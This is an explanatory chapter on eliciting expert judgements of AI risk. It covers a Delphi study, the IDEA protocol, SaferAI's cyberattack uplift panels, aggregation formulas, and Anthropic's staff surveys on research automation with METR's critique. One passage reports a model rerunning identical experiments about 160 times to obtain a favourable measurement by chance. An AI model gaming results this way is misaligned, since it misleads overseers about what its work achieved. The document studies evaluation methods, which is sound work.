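Organisers can recruit far more people when the entry rules are looser. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 Delphi study, defined an expert as anyone with substantial knowledge, professional experience or research contributions related to harms from AI. It accepted two years of relevant work at an AI laboratory, think tank, government agency or university as proof.

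Its organisers invited 826 people by direct email or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 or so participants apparently came through a public self-nomination form and appeals on professional networks, which reached an unknown number of people. Of the 272 participants, 214 (79%) finished all three rounds.

The participants came from 37 countries and rated 24 kinds of risk, from privacy violations to AI-enabled weapons. Each rated the severity of only the risks they considered themselves knowledgeable about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. A stricter definition of expertise would probably have left some risks with hardly any. Most participants put the expected harm from many risks around the middle of the scale, but they disagreed sharply about the probability of a catastrophe. With a panel of six, an organiser couldn't have told whether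 such disagreement reflected a split in the field or one unusual member.

Extra raters add much less to the accuracy of the average. If the raters' errors had a correlation of 0.3, 34 raters would be equivalent to 3.1 independent experts, and 163 raters to 3.3.

The study's panel gave an average probability of 21.5% that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no further measures. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. The 95% confidence interval, from 16.9% to 26.4%, shows roughly how much the average might have changed if the organisers had drawn another group of similar people. It doesn't account for any error that such people share. The organisers describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

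The broad definition also lets someone qualify through work on AI policy and then declare herself knowledgeable about weapons. Self-ratings were a poor guide to individual accuracy in Dalkey's experiment at RAND, and the Delphi study had no test questions to check them. The organisers chose AI risk specialists over proven forecasters because they thought generalists lacked the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. They acknowledge that this choice may have made their panel less well calibrated.

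The figures are difficult to check against outside sources. The organisers consider them broadly consistent, within a factor of ten, with estimates from forecasting platforms. Earlier tournaments produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030, but one of them set the threshold at 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study set it at one million. The tournaments' figures may differ from the Delphi study's because of the definitions, the participants or both.

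A loose definition of an expert therefore works better for ranking a broad set of concerns than for making a decision that depends on one probability. A government deciding which of 24 risks to examine more closely can start with this panel's answers. A developer deciding whether a particular model gives beginners dangerous help would learn more from eight people who know the laboratory work and have used the model.

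### Refusals, payment and interests

The formula for effective panel size treats experts' errors as random, but recruitment can push them all in the same direction. Suppose half of a field puts the chance of some disaster at 20% and the other half at 5%, so the field's average is 12.5%. If 30% of the worried half accept an invitation but only 10% of the others do, the panel's average is about 16%. Sending ten times as many invitations would give the same average, with a narrower and more misleading confidence interval.

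The Delphi study's organisers note that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in. About 79% of the participants came from Europe or North America. Dropouts can also skew the panel, because people who disagree with the emerging majority may lose interest sooner. Delphi organisers can easily check for this, since they already have the first-round answers of everyone who left.

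Refusals may also remove the best-informed people from a panel. Most of the scientists who withdrew from the OECD's survey cited lack of time or interest, but Baret and colleagues add that those working in industry were often uncomfortable taking part because of business secrecy. In AI, people in industry are often the ones who have seen the newest systems. A developer can avoid the secrecy problem by asking only its own staff, but this creates a conflict of interest.

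Paying experts helps to recruit them, at least a little. The OECD randomly divided the 44 experienced scientists who had replied to its first email into four groups of 11. It offered one group €800, another co-authorship of a report, a third both, and the fourth nothing. More than half of those offered only money completed the survey, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship. The group offered both had the highest completion rate. With groups this small, one or two people could have changed the results considerably.

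Most of the scientists who completed the survey said they did so because the questions interested them, and co-authorship ranked last among their reasons. The OECD asked only people who had finished, so their answers are weak evidence of what would have persuaded the rest. Baret and colleagues suspect that people in industry would want more than €800. A modest fee may therefore skew a panel towards academics and students, even though it doesn't reward any particular answer.

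Asking existing members to recommend candidates is convenient, but it may make a panel more uniform. People tend to recommend colleagues with similar training, which would make members' errors more correlated. Hanea and colleagues cite research that found no link between either peer recommendations or credentials and the quality of people's judgements about uncertain facts. They advise recruiting people who differ in knowledge, age, experience and gender, because these differences roughly indicate differences in how people think.

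Baret and colleagues view recommendations more favourably, because the core group had recommended 77% of the experienced scientists who replied. But it had also recommended 70% of those the OECD approached, and the response rates of recommended and other scientists did not differ significantly.

Members may also have a stake in the answer. Some of the Delphi study's participants may work for organisations with a commercial or political interest in AI, and many are co-authors of the published study. The organisers, who declare no competing interests, argue that collecting answers anonymously and publishing only combined results limits the influence of individual interests. That is reasonable when members' interests bias their answers in different directions. If most members are paid to work on AI risk, or most work for companies that sell AI, averaging will not remove the bias from that shared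 interest, just as it does not remove a shared error. An organiser can at least publish the results separately by type of employer, so that readers can see whether the groups differ.

### Before convening a panel

An organiser should begin by listing the people who could answer the question, by name where possible. The organiser can also note what each person knows about the risk and when they last worked with a current AI model. Even if the list is long, the question may be one that nobody could have learned to answer.

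The length of the list then shows whether the plan is realistic. About 11% of the experienced scientists the OECD approached completed its survey, so an organiser with a similarly demanding task would need about 95 names to get ten answers. At the Delphi study's rates of response and completion, 65 names would be enough. Someone with a list of 30 should expect three to five answers and, before sending invitations, would do better to shorten the task, offer more money or consider a substitute for experts.

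Hanea and colleagues repeat advice that 20 questions a day is a reasonable workload, though they know of no study that measured how the number of questions affects the quality of the answers. At that pace, a risk model with 20 uncertain values at five levels of AI capability, or 100 questions, would take each expert five days in the first round alone. If few experts can spare a week, the organiser may get better answers by asking only about the few values that most affect the result.

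Next, the organisers can sort the candidates by employer, training and main sources of evidence. If ten candidates fall into two groups, and the members of each group rely on the same few studies, the panel may provide little more information than two independent opinions. The next invitation should then go to someone outside both groups. If no candidate knows both the risk and AI, the organisers should schedule time for the specialists to explain their fields to one another before they give final answers.

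The organiser should ask everyone invited, including those who decline, one short question on the subject, such as whether they expect the risk to rise or fall over the next year. If those who decline give noticeably different answers from those who accept, the panel is unlikely to represent the field. It also helps to decide in advance how many people must finish. If fewer than five do, it is safer to publish each person's estimate and reasons than an average, which one person's answer could change substantially.

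## Putting the question to a panel and combining the answers

After finding experts, the organisers must decide how to word the question, when the experts may talk to one another and what to do when their answers differ. SaferAI, which develops methods for managing AI risk, faced these decisions in two studies of AI-assisted cyberattacks and used a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Researchers first developed IDEA to help the Australian government with biosecurity decisions.

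### The IDEA procedure

Each expert first investigates the question independently and answers privately. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues let experts consult anyone except other panel members. They recommend holding back background data until everyone has answered once, because people tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one.

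When the answer is a quantity, such as how many criminal groups will attempt a certain kind of attack next year, IDEA uses a four-step question:

1. What is the lowest plausible number?
2. What is the highest plausible number?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between your lowest and your highest?

The order of the steps matters because someone who starts with a best guess tends to stay near it and give too narrow a range. Starting with the extremes makes her look for reasons why the number might be very low or very high. For questions about whether a single event will happen, organisers leave out the fourth step because it would ask her how confident she is in her own degree of confidence.

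Experts choose different confidence levels, so an analyst converts their ranges to a common level, usually 80% or 90%, before anyone compares them. Write *L* for the lowest number, *B* for the best guess, *U* for the highest number, *C* for the expert's confidence and *S* for the common level:

lower limit = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*

upper limit = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*

Suppose an expert's best guess is 30 groups, and she is 60% confident that the number lies between 20 and 60. Converted to 80% confidence, her range runs from about 17 to 70. This conversion is rough because it widens the range by a third, whereas the range would widen by about half if her uncertainty followed a bell curve. Hemming and colleagues use it because it is easy to explain, and they ask experts to correct any converted range that doesn't match what they believe. They let experts choose their own confidence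 level because earlier research found that people were less overconfident when they did so, although asking everyone for an 80% range would be simpler.

The experts then see everyone's answers on a graph, under code names, and discuss them. A facilitator asks what could make the true number very high or very low, and clears up differences in how people read the question. In one exercise, a group estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. Their first average was 10.16, because one person's estimate was far above the others, which were all 0.5 or lower. After the discussion, that person and two others changed their estimates, and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

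Deleting the outlier would also have brought the average closer to the truth. But an expert who gives an outlying estimate may know something the others don't, so Hemming and colleagues advise removing an estimate only if it is clearly impossible.

After the discussion, each expert gives a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these estimates mathematically. The experts don't have to agree. Hemming and colleagues allow two to six weeks for the whole exercise, after two weeks to four months of preparation.

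### How IDEA differs from Delphi and the Sheffield method

Classical Delphi, RAND's method of anonymous questionnaires, has no discussion. A misreading may survive from one round to the next because nobody asks people with unusual answers what they meant. IDEA adds a discussion to fix this. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to score emerging issues in biological engineering, describes it as a recent evolution of Delphi. The scan's organisers kept scores anonymous in both rounds so that peer pressure wouldn't distort them.

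In the Sheffield method, a group agrees on a single probability distribution, which shows how likely each possible value is. A European Food Safety Authority working group used it in *Update of the Scientific Opinion on the risks to plant health*, which concerns *Xylella fastidiosa*, a bacterium that attacks plants. Each expert privately judged a low value that the truth had a 1% chance of falling below and a high value that it had a 1% chance of exceeding. The group discussed and agreed on these limits before moving on to the middle of the distribution. It then fitted a smooth curve to the agreed values and reviewed the result.

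Organisers don't always use the Sheffield method this way. *Remote, real-time expert elicitation to determine the prior probability distribution* adapted it for a clinical trial on infants with a lung infection, fitting a separate curve to each expert's answers. The paper describes the method as closely aligned with IDEA. Readers therefore need to check whether a published curve shows the panel's agreed view or one expert's opinion.

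An analyst can put a probability distribution agreed by the panel straight into a risk model, but if the members reached it by compromise, it may not describe what any of them believes. Reporting their answers separately shows when a minority is more worried than the rest.

### A test on the Great Barrier Reef

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the procedure on questions whose answers were due within months. They divided 76 people into eight groups and asked them to estimate 14 quantities on the reef, such as the water temperature and the commercial catch of coral trout. Fifty-eight people stayed for the second round, and the answers to 13 of the questions became known.

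Of the 44 people who changed at least one best guess after the discussion, 36 became more accurate. The groups' averages were more accurate still, and in the second round six of the eight beat three-quarters of the individuals. The groups' 80% ranges contained the correct answer about 77% of the time, up from 69% before the discussion.

Averaging answers seems to have reduced error more than discussion did. On the study's error scale, where lower is better, the median individual scored 0.042 in the first round and the median group scored 0.032. In the second round, the median group's score fell only to 0.027. When a group's average changed, it moved closer to the truth only about half the time.

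The study had no control group that revised its answers without discussion, so a second look at the questions may have produced some of the improvement. The participants could also draw on years of reef monitoring, while experts who estimate uplift from AI have much less data to discuss.

### The Cybench pilot

SaferAI's first study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), tried to turn scores on Cybench, the computer security benchmark, into the chance that an attack succeeds. In its scenario, a criminal group breaks into a large American company by sending its staff deceptive emails. The panel estimated only the chance that the group then creates and installs working malware. Professional forecasters in a separate study had put this chance at 25% without help from AI, and the organisers gave the panel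 that figure as a baseline.

Cybench has 40 puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text, typically by exploiting a weakness in a program. For each puzzle, the benchmark records how long the fastest human team took, which gives a rough measure of difficulty. The organisers picked five puzzles, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, the experts assumed it was the hardest puzzle the AI model could solve, and estimated the criminals' chance of success with that model's help.

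The organisers invited 20 specialists in AI and cybersecurity, and 11 accepted. Two couldn't attend and two left after an hour, so seven remained. Murray and colleagues then excluded the answers of two people who had misread the question. The published table shows answers from seven people for the two easiest puzzles and from five for the other three.

The online workshop lasted two hours, whereas IDEA normally takes weeks. The organisers divided the experts into two groups, separating those from the same organisation. The experts had 15 minutes per puzzle: seven and a half to read about it and give a first estimate, five for discussion and two and a half for a second estimate.

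This table gives the average second estimates of the five people who answered every puzzle, three in group A and two in group B.

| Hardest puzzle the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 27.5% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
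| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues conclude that the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. A model that could solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

Some of the rise may come from the design. The experts saw the puzzles in order of difficulty, and several said they had felt drawn to raise their estimate each time, though one lowered an estimate from 45% to 40% between the second puzzle and the third, which seemed more tedious than difficult. The 25% baseline may also have held the estimates down. Organisers could reduce the first effect by shuffling the puzzles, but the second is harder to avoid because experts can't estimate a change without knowing the starting point.

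### Why the two groups disagreed

Group A thought that a model that could solve hard puzzles would help criminal groups a lot, because many of them have limited technical skills. Its members also thought the harder puzzles came close to real malware work. Group B argued that each puzzle is an isolated problem, whereas writing real malware means dealing with many connected problems at once. Its members added that few people know how to get good work out of a language model. One of them said they could not solve the four-hour puzzle in that time, but still put the criminals' chance at only 33%.

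The two groups never heard each other's arguments, and talking separately seems to have widened their disagreement. On Just Another Pickle Jail, their average estimates were 52% and 33.5% before the discussions and 58% and 33% after, so the gap grew from about 18 points to 25. With only five experts, we can't tell whether they would have disagreed this much anyway. A joint session at the end, in which each group explained its reasoning to the other, would have helped answer this.

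Both groups of experts accepted that the model could solve the puzzle. They disagreed mainly on how much this revealed about a criminal's chance of succeeding in a real attack, and Cybench contains no evidence on that point. Murray and colleagues suggest that the greatest uncertainty about AI risk may come from not knowing which measurements matter, rather than from having too few.

If so, building more puzzles of the same kind won't help. Murray and colleagues recommend combining tests with different weaknesses and running trials that measure how much the model helps people with realistic work. For example, a trial could give a model to programmers of modest ability and ask them to build a harmless program that gets past a test network's defences. If they did barely better than programmers without the model, group A would have to lower its estimate. The trial would still close only part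 of the gap, since recruited programmers may differ from criminals in skill, patience and motivation.

### Turning five answers into one

*Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* distinguishes two ways to combine forecasts. The group can agree on a figure, or an analyst can apply a formula. The pilot's second estimates for Just Another Pickle Jail, which were 60%, 55% and 60% in group A and 33% and 33% in group B, show how much the formula matters.

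The mean is the sum of the answers divided by five, and the median is the middle answer. A third formula converts each probability *p* to its log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), averages those and converts the result back to a probability. The last column below shows the results if one of the people who said 60% had agreed with group B and said 33%.

| Formula | Actual answers | One person changes sides |
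|---|---|---|
| Mean | 48% | 43% |
| Median | 55% | 33% |
| Average log-odds | 48% | 42% |

The median protects against a single wild answer, like the one in the starfish exercise. On a divided panel, however, it falls within the larger group's answers, and one person can change it substantially. SaferAI's panel split three to two partly because some experts had dropped out, which is a poor reason for a risk estimate to be 55% instead of 33%.

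The mean and the average log-odds are almost equal here because every answer is fairly close to 50%, but they can differ greatly for rare events. If one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and another at 0.1%, the mean is about 5% and averaging the log-odds gives about 1%. The mean makes sense if one expert is right and we can't tell which, because an even chance of 10% or 0.1% comes to about 5%. Averaging log-odds makes more sense if both answers are imprecise readings of the same evidence. Organisers should choose the formula before they see the answers, so that they can't pick the one that gives the result they want.

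No formula for combining the pilot's answers solves their main problem, which is that the panel split into two groups. Nobody gave a figure between 33% and 55%, so the mean of 48% describes a view that no one on the panel held. Compared with the 25% baseline, group A expected the model to add about 33 percentage points to the criminals' chance of success, and group B expected it to add 8. If a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model that added 20 points, group A would say that the model was well above that threshold, and group B would say that it was well below. The mean, at 23 points above the baseline, would put the model just over the threshold.

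The developer would learn more from the two group averages, 58% and 33%, together with the reasons for each. It could then apply the safeguards as a precaution while testing whether skill at puzzles carries over to real malware work.

Some organisers give more weight to experts who have been accurate on earlier questions, but the pilot had no such record to use.

### Combining ranges

When experts give ranges, as they normally do under IDEA, the usual practice is to average the lower limits, best guesses and upper limits separately. This is quick and easy to explain, but it can hide a disagreement. Suppose one expert's 80% range for the number of criminal groups is 10 to 20 and another's is 40 to 50. Averaging the limits gives 25 to 35, which is as narrow as either original range, even though both experts think the truth probably lies outside it.

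An analyst can instead average the two experts' probability distributions, which gives each possible number the average of the probabilities they assign to it. If both experts' uncertainty follows a bell curve, the combined 80% range runs from about 12 to 48. This range is less precise, but it reflects both experts' opinions.

Averaging the limits passed a statistical test of accuracy in only 18 of 33 elicitations, according to a review cited by Hemming in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*. Hemming concludes that the method tends to produce informative but overconfident ranges, and that organisers have to decide whether informativeness or accuracy matters more to them. For a capability threshold, overconfidence is probably a worse fault than uninformative ranges, because it can cut off the highest values.

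### Nine experts on a ransomware attack

SaferAI then ran a longer study of a full attack, in which criminals break into a small company, lock its data and demand a ransom. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert gave 50 sets of answers, covering ten parts of the attack at five levels of AI ability, and revised them after an online workshop led by superforecasters. Besides Cybench, the study used BountyBench, a benchmark of real weaknesses in real software, which should narrow the inference gap somewhat.

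The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about the probability that a step succeeds. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same.

Murray and colleagues point out that the scales may partly explain this. A probability can't exceed 100%, so if a step already succeeds 40% of the time, AI can make it at most two and a half times as likely to succeed. The number of attackers has no similar limit. The experts may also have had less practice at judging quantities, which depend on what criminals decide to do.

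In the pilot, by contrast, disagreement about a probability grew sharply as the puzzles got harder. Answers were within three percentage points of each other on the easiest puzzle and ranged from 38% to 75% on the hardest. The difference may be because the pilot's two groups talked separately. But the pilot covered a single step of a different attack, so the comparison is weak.

The spread on quantities matters because a risk model multiplies its parts. If the experts' estimates of a step's chance of success run from 30% to 45%, the total risk varies by a factor of 1.5. If their estimates of the number of attackers run from 50 to 1,000, the total varies by a factor of 20. An organiser with little time for discussion should therefore usually spend it on the quantities.

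Murray and colleagues also checked whether the experts gave wider ranges when they were further from the group's average. An expert who knows that most of her colleagues disagree with her has some reason to be less sure. The correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and their distance from the average varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. An expert with a low correlation isn't necessarily overconfident, since she may have good evidence that the others lack. Some individual answers showed clearer problems. One expert gave a figure for attacks with AI that was a third of the baseline without it, apparently because he or she had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

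To calculate the total risk, the study fitted a distribution to each answer and ran a simulation that drew thousands of possible outcomes. Each draw used one randomly chosen expert's answers for the whole attack. Suppose one expert expects 100 attackers with a 60% chance of success, and another expects 10 attackers with a 30% chance. If each attacker tries once, they expect 60 and 3 successful attacks, or 31.5 on average. Averaging each part first would give 55 attackers with a 45% chance, or about 25 successful attacks. Keeping each expert's answers together accounts for the fact that the expert who expects more attackers also expects them to succeed more often.

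For their simulation, Murray and colleagues also had to interpret the phrase "best guess", which IDEA leaves undefined. They took it to mean the single most likely value, because research suggests that people usually report that. For lopsided quantities, it can be far below the average. For example, if the number of attackers must be between 1 and 30 and is most likely to be 2, the formula they used for quantities gives an average of (1 + 4 × 2 + 30)/6, or 6.5. An analyst who put the best guess of 2 into a risk model would understate the expected harm by more than two-thirds.

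### When the wording changes the answer

The pilot's experts kept asking for details that the question had left out. They wanted to know how good the company's defences were, how much time the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or had done so once. Murray and colleagues noticed that people were answering with slightly different assumptions. On the easiest puzzle, one expert's estimate fell from 75% to 30% after five minutes of discussion. Checking the wording in advance helps but doesn't catch every ambiguity. The agencies that collect the data had reviewed the reef questions, but Hemming and colleagues still found two of them ambiguous once the answers came in.

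Wording can also move the average of a very large group. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asked in two ways when machines would be able to do all human work. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but it reached 50% only in 2116 when the question was about every occupation instead.

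The two dates should be close together, because a machine that could do every task of a nurse or a judge could do the whole job. Perhaps the word "occupation" made people picture a particular job and everything about it that seems hard to automate. The change of wording moved the forecast by 69 years, and a reader who saw only one of the questions would not have known this. A small panel can answer both versions and then discuss why the dates differ.

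Organisers can also misreport what they asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, collects regular forecasts from more than 300 experts. In an early question, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would say in December 2030 that each description was closest to reality. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. In the first version of its report, the institute presented this expected share of the panel as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

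A forecast of how a panel will vote is not a probability that something will happen, and two experts can give the same forecast while disagreeing about that probability. Suppose one expert is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. Another thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to call progress rapid if it is, and 6% to call it rapid if it isn't, so she also forecasts a vote of about 23% (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 6%).

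After readers pointed out the problem, the institute changed the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid description. The corrected report was accurate, but it couldn't give the experts' own probabilities of rapid progress because nobody had asked for them.

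## Judgements by a developer's own staff

Sometimes the people who know most about a new AI model all work for the company that built it. They have used the model in their daily work before its release, while outside specialists may get only a few days with it. A panel of these employees is well informed, but its members have a stake in its findings.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published results from three surveys asking its own staff whether a model could replace a junior colleague. The safety policy that applied to the first two surveys set a capability threshold, which a model crossed if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. AI development might then speed up so much that the company's safeguards could not keep pace.

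Anthropic had tried to rule out the possibility that its models could do a researcher's job by giving them tests, such as making a piece of machine-learning code run faster. A model that failed these tests clearly couldn't do the job. By late 2025 its models were passing most of them, and a pass proves much less than a failure, because a researcher also has to manage vague projects that last for weeks.

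### Three surveys

A developer reports its tests of a model in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a survey of 18 technical staff, most of them recruited from the 30 heaviest users of the company's coding tool. Each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks, kept notes and transcripts, and said whether it could completely automate a junior researcher. Anthropic would rule out such automation if fewer than half said yes and the median estimate of the productivity gain was below threefold. Nobody said yes, although two people called the model a near-complete replacement, with caveats. The median estimate of the gain was 100%, or twofold.

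The rule was lenient, since eight of the 18 could have said yes without breaking it. But the survey was only supporting evidence, and the model had barely reached the limits Anthropic had set on its tests.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the tests were even less useful, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) bases its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic included people from infrastructure and general research this time, because the heaviest users may do work that is unusually easy to automate. Anthropic now asked whether the model had a better than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools and guides its work).

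Eleven of the 16 people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Some of these five had also given inconsistent answers, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with help. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that each had either meant a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the result as 0 of 16.

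For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 people and held no follow-up conversations, though it suspected that these conversations would have lowered the numbers. The survey also mattered less under a revised policy, which had moved the threshold to replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers, or roughly doubling the pace of AI progress through automation. The main evidence was now the judgement of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who drew on conversations with employees and observations of their work.

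| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 18 | 16 | 18 |
| Said the model could already do the job | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Said it might within three months | Not asked | 3 (likely) | 4 (50% chance) |
| Follow-up | None reported | With those five | None |
| Weight of the survey | Supporting | Main evidence | Minor |

Before any follow-up, 31% of the Opus 4.6 respondents and 28% of the Mythos Preview respondents gave one of the two worrying answers. Most of the rise in the reported results, from none of the staff to more than a quarter, comes from the change in procedure.

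### METR's review

Anthropic's company-wide *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from automated research as "very low", mainly on the basis of the Opus 4.6 survey. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, examined the argument for that rating in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate to show it, and would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only Anthropic's report.

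One of METR's main objections was that the lowest answer option, "unlikely", covered everything below 50%. The result would be 0 of 16 whether all sixteen people put the chance at 1% or at 45%. METR recommends adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

METR's trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had also left it sceptical that people answer surveys on this subject accurately. It especially doubted that staff could judge what a model they had hardly used would do with better scaffolding. One of Anthropic's own tests supports this doubt. Opus 4.6 made a piece of code run 190 times faster with the standard scaffolding and 427 times faster with an experimental version. Someone who knew only the standard version would have had little reason to expect such a difference.

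Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because AI could greatly accelerate research without replacing anyone, for example by running all the experiments while people still chose the direction. METR also wanted Anthropic to argue explicitly that automation would reach AI research before other dangerous fields.

METR considered some other faults minor. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs to the decision on stronger safeguards. The key question appeared in a table about abilities the company didn't expect to see within three months. The sample was also small. If 17% of all technical staff would have said yes, a random sample of 16 would still include none of them about 5% of the time.

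Another significant objection in the original version of the review was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" (METR, 2026). One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly said that the chance was below 50%, so the accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR removed this objection from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

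In its May review, METR accepted the conclusion largely because of outside evidence. It had measured the length of software tasks the model could complete. The public had also used the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. This is better evidence than the survey, but Anthropic couldn't have used the evidence from public use when it released the model in February.

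The review was not fully independent either. Anthropic could veto its publication, and METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR had no reason to think the conversations had put strong pressure on anyone. METR hopes to avoid the general veto in future.

### Comparison with a structured elicitation

The staff surveys fell short of the IDEA procedure, with its private estimates and code names, in several ways.

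**Independence.** The respondents all worked for the same company, used the same tools and probably heard the same internal news about the model. The effective panel size was therefore probably well below 16. Asking people about their own area of work may have helped a little, because an infrastructure engineer and a researcher see the model fail in different ways.

Anthropic knew who had given each answer and wrote directly to only the five people whose answers implied more risk. Checking unusual answers is reasonable, and IDEA's facilitators do it too. But some of the eleven people who said "unlikely" may have imagined too high a threshold, and nobody asked them, so the follow-up could reduce the count of five but not increase it. It would have been fairer to ask all sixteen how they had understood the question, and then have them answer again in private.

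The Opus 4.5 participants kept notes and transcripts, which is close to the written record of reasons that a structured elicitation requires. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic published general themes, such as the model's lack of "taste" and its trouble keeping track of large codebases, so readers can't tell whether the people who gave higher estimates had seen something the others missed.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also published examples of the model's failures. In one, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, most of which reran identical code to get a favourable measurement by chance. An outsider can assess that example without relying on anyone's estimate, although Anthropic chose which examples to publish.

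None of the published answers includes a range. Staff estimates of the productivity gain from Opus 4.6 ran from 30% to 700%, which shows how much the staff disagreed but not how sure any of them was.

### Stake in the answer

Anthropic's staff benefit when the company does well, and a "yes" could have brought delays and extra work for their colleagues. Outside experts can have interests too, but employees' interests probably bias them in the same direction, so averaging their answers won't cancel out the bias.

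The direction of the bias is harder to determine. Staff might understate a model's abilities because they want to avoid triggering safeguards, or overstate them because they are proud of their work. In the first weeks of Mythos Preview's internal use, people at Anthropic claimed several times that it had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up these claims and found that each contribution was real, but smaller than people had thought or of a different kind. As with the Opus 4.6 survey, Anthropic mainly checked claims that made the model look capable, and this time it acknowledged that this introduced some selection bias.

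A developer can reduce the conflict by making an unwelcome answer less burdensome. Before Anthropic surveyed staff about Opus 4.6, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for any model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. Crossing the threshold would have required a similar report and a level of security that the company already had in place. A "yes" would have caused little extra work, so staff had less reason to avoid it. But the *Risk Report* then used the same survey to support its "very low" rating, where five worrying answers would have been harder to accommodate.

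The developer could also hire an outside organisation to run the survey and keep the names. The respondents would still be employees, but their managers couldn't see who had said what, and someone without a stake in the release would decide which answers to check.

### Why ask insiders at all

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside companies. This argument is strong when the question is whether AI can replace a junior researcher. Anthropic's staff know what the job involves, use the models every day and often find out quickly when a model's work is wrong, so they have much of the practice and feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled judgement.

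A developer's staff mainly have experience with what a model can do now. They have had far less practice at predicting what three months of better scaffolding would add. The Opus 4.6 survey asked about both in a single question, so it partly wasted the respondents' main advantage. A better survey would have asked for the model's current success rate on particular kinds of work, and separately for a forecast of how much that rate would improve.

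Outsiders can fill some of the gap. Before the release of Mythos Preview, external testers gave an early version an unpublished machine-learning problem. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. But Mythos Preview had too little time to run many experiments, and Anthropic notes that the problem was better defined and easier to check than much AI research. Staff see more of the ill-defined work, where the models' remaining weaknesses seem to lie.

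### After the surveys

Anthropic's rule for Opus 4.5, which required a median productivity gain below threefold, would have been hard to apply to Mythos Preview. According to gentic.news, a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026 gave a median of about fourfold for Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports a similar average but argues that research doesn't speed up in proportion, partly because experiments also need computing power. It estimates that productivity would have to rise about ten times more than its staff reported to double the pace of progress. The difficult judgement therefore shifts from whether a model can replace a researcher to how strongly progress depends on researchers' output.

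Anthropic also began combining the results of many benchmarks into a single measure and comparing its recent rate of growth with the earlier rate. Growth had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the company divided the two periods. To find out why, it interviewed the people involved and concluded that human research was responsible. The company therefore needed its employees' judgement to explain a trend it had measured, and it calls this the evidence it is least able to substantiate publicly.

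Some later decisions relied on comparisons with earlier models. In May, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 didn't advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview, so the earlier judgement about Mythos Preview still mattered. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said that outside testing by METR was consistent with its own assessment.

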